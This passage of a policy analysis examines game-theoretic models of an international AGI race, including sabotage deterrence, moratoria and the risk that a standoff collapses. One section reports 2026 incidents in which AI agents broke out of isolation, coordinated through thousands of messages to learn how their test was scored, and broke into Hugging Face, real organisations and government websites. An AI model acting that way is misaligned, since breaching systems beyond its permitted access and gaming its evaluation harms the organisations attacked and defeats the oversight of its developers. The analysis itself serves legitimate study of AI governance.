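Suppose a country can deploy an AGI now, the prize for deploying first is worth 100, and any AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each country loses 1,000. The expected value of deploying is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If the country waits, its rival deploys instead, and the expected value is −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Deploying is better by 80. If each country would lose 10,000 in the disaster, deploying is worth −1,920 and waiting −2,000, so deploying is still better by 80. Tan calls the range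 of conditions in which countries deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". It grows with the size of the disaster, because a larger disaster lowers the expected value of deploying but doesn't change its advantage over waiting.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the country waits. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is much better than −120. A threat of sabotage that reliably stopped the rival, or an agreement that the country trusted, would make waiting the better choice. Tan's model is therefore more a description of what happens when deterrence fails and each government thinks the other is about to finish than an argument against deterrence.

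Tan argues that verification slows the race while AGI is in development but makes it less stable at the end, when one country could break out. That is a problem for anyone who hopes that inspections will replace threats. The instability might arise because good inspectors would tell each government when the other was about to succeed, and a government that learned it was a month behind could act before its rival finished. Tan suggests sharing the benefits of AGI so that coming second is no longer a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an agreement on sharing benefits, but only for the joint project that would follow the standoff. On Tan's reasoning, governments would need at least part of that agreement before inspections reached the final stage.

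Tan also predicts that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, because the first country to finish would still win the prize. The events of 2026 don't show whether this is right. OpenAI paused some of its work after several alarming incidents, but it had its own safeguards to repair, and no government made its companies stop.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed. They ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interests. A state can pause, which they treat as safe, or race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They chose that figure in light of surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of human control. Whether a moratorium serves each state's interests then depends on how far ahead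 the leader is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain states are that anyone can build superintelligence.

Four situations can follow. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause without needing assurance from the other. If they fear it too little, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races to catch up. A smaller prize for the winner makes pausing easier. So does more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, because a race that nobody may be able to win is less tempting.

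In MAIM, the state threatening sabotage has typically fallen behind, so the theory fits badly with a case in which the leader pauses while the follower races. In that case, the leader needs the threat to keep a less cautious follower from overtaking it. The United States, with a moderate lead, might have to threaten China's data centres to slow its own AI development.

Roussel and colleagues concede that there is currently little room for a moratorium, but argue that the room is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Their model, however, depends on what governments fear, and public polls are only indirect evidence of that. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on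 AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for both the United States and China. When Martin and Kelly wrote in November, neither government was acting as if it agreed.

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from different assumptions about whether a country that holds back expects its rival to do the same. The risk of a shared catastrophe gives a country reason to hold back only if its rival would hold back too. Threats and inspections matter mainly because they could change what each country expects.

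### Mistaking accidents for sabotage

The models also assume that someone decides to attack. In 2026 AI agents broke into computer systems without orders from any government or even their own developer. According to OpenAI's incident report, its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test they were taking was scored.

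Anthropic took longer to discover that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty security tests, some as far back as April. It disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

If the July agents had broken into a Chinese AI company during a sabotage standoff, Chinese investigators would have found a skilled, coordinated attack by hundreds of intruders. They might well have traced it to the computers of an American company that was trying to build superintelligence. They would have identified the source correctly but misunderstood the reason for the attack. An American denial in the first week would have been sincere but uninformed, because OpenAI did not yet know what had happened. A later explanation that the agents were trying to understand a test would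 have sounded absurd.

RAND exercises suggest that officials might handle such a week badly. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times, with participants playing the American officials who advise the president. They faced a major cyberattack and struggled to work out who was behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and physical attacks overlapped so much that players had trouble deciding who was responsible and how to respond in time.

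A rival can misread even a deliberate signal. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation between Americans and Chinese that Swaine helped organise. The American team thought it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing for combat.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out an attack. But the more a government expects sabotage, the more readily it will mistake an accident for sabotage. Suppose AI agents from one country break into a rival's AI companies ten times a year, the rival wrongly blames the first country's government in one case out of ten, and one in 20 of these mistakes leads to an open attack. That adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05 open attacks a year, about half the rate in the nuclear cases.

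Runaway agents could also make a crisis easier to calm. A government that had ordered an attack could blame a company's agents, and a victim that did not want a war could pretend to believe this, much as Syria's denials helped it avoid a war with Israel. It would also help if companies promptly disclosed attacks by their agents, as would the channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September. But companies might not disclose promptly in a standoff, since admitting that their agents had attacked a foreign rival might invite an attack on them.

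### Weighing the extra time against the risk of war

Suppose that a standoff is meant to last at most *D* years, until governments reach a safer arrangement, and that it collapses at a constant rate *h* per year. The chance that it survives *D* years is e^(−*hD*), and its expected duration is (1 − e^(−*hD*))/*h* years. With *h* = 0.2, it has an 82% chance of surviving one year and a 37% chance of surviving five, so a standoff planned to last five years has a 63% chance of collapsing early.

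In the earlier example, a ceiling inside the alignment window reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 5 percentage points for each year it lasted. At *h* = 0.2, a standoff planned for five years would last about 3.2 years on average, which would reduce the risk by roughly 16 points. It would also have about a 63% chance of collapsing before the five years ended. If about 25% of collapses (16/63) were as bad as an AI catastrophe, the standoff would do as much harm as good.

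The same method works for other values. The expected gain is the yearly reduction in risk multiplied by the expected time, and the chance of collapse is *h* multiplied by the expected time. The expected time cancels out, so the break-even share is the yearly reduction divided by *h*, however long the standoff is meant to last. The last three columns of the table give this share for the ceiling inside the window, the lower ceiling (which reduced the risk by about 3 points a year), and the ceiling inside the window if alignment is ten times as hard (about 1.25 points a year).

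| Collapse rate *h* | Expected years, out of 5 | Chance of collapse within 5 years | Break-even at 5 points a year | Break-even at 3 points a year | Break-even at 1.25 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 39% | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 63% | 25% | 15% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 78% | 17% | 10% | 4% |

The calculation treats every year of delay as equally valuable. The first years are probably worth more, which strengthens the case for a standoff that may be short. But if the standoff collapsed, the chips that had piled up during the stall would become available and speed up the race that followed, which weakens the case.

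Many collapses would not be disasters. One side might cheat, the other might resume its own work, and the world would be back in an open race, having gained some time. A government might sabotage a data centre and the victim might treat it as an accident. Suppose that, at *h* = 0.2, one collapse in 20 led to a war as bad as an AI catastrophe and the rest did no lasting harm. The standoff would add about 3 points of war risk, much less than the 16 points of AI risk it removed. If alignment were ten times as hard, the standoff would remove only about 4 points, nearly the same as it added. With the low ceiling as well, it would remove about 2 and make things worse.

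Whether a war would be worse than an AI catastrophe, and by how much, is a separate judgement. A nuclear war between the United States and China could kill hundreds of millions of people, but humanity would probably survive it. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future might consider such a war only a small fraction as bad as extinction, and would accept a higher chance of war to prevent an AI catastrophe than someone who counts only people alive today.

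An open race can also lead to war, so only the risk that a standoff adds should count against it. If an open race would last about a year and carry a 20% chance of an attack, the standoff in the first example would raise that chance by 43 points, to 63%. The break-even share would then rise from 25% to 16/43, or about 37%. If rivals feared the end of an open race so much that 70% of such races would lead to an attack, a standoff with a 63% chance of collapse would lower the risk of war and also give researchers more time.
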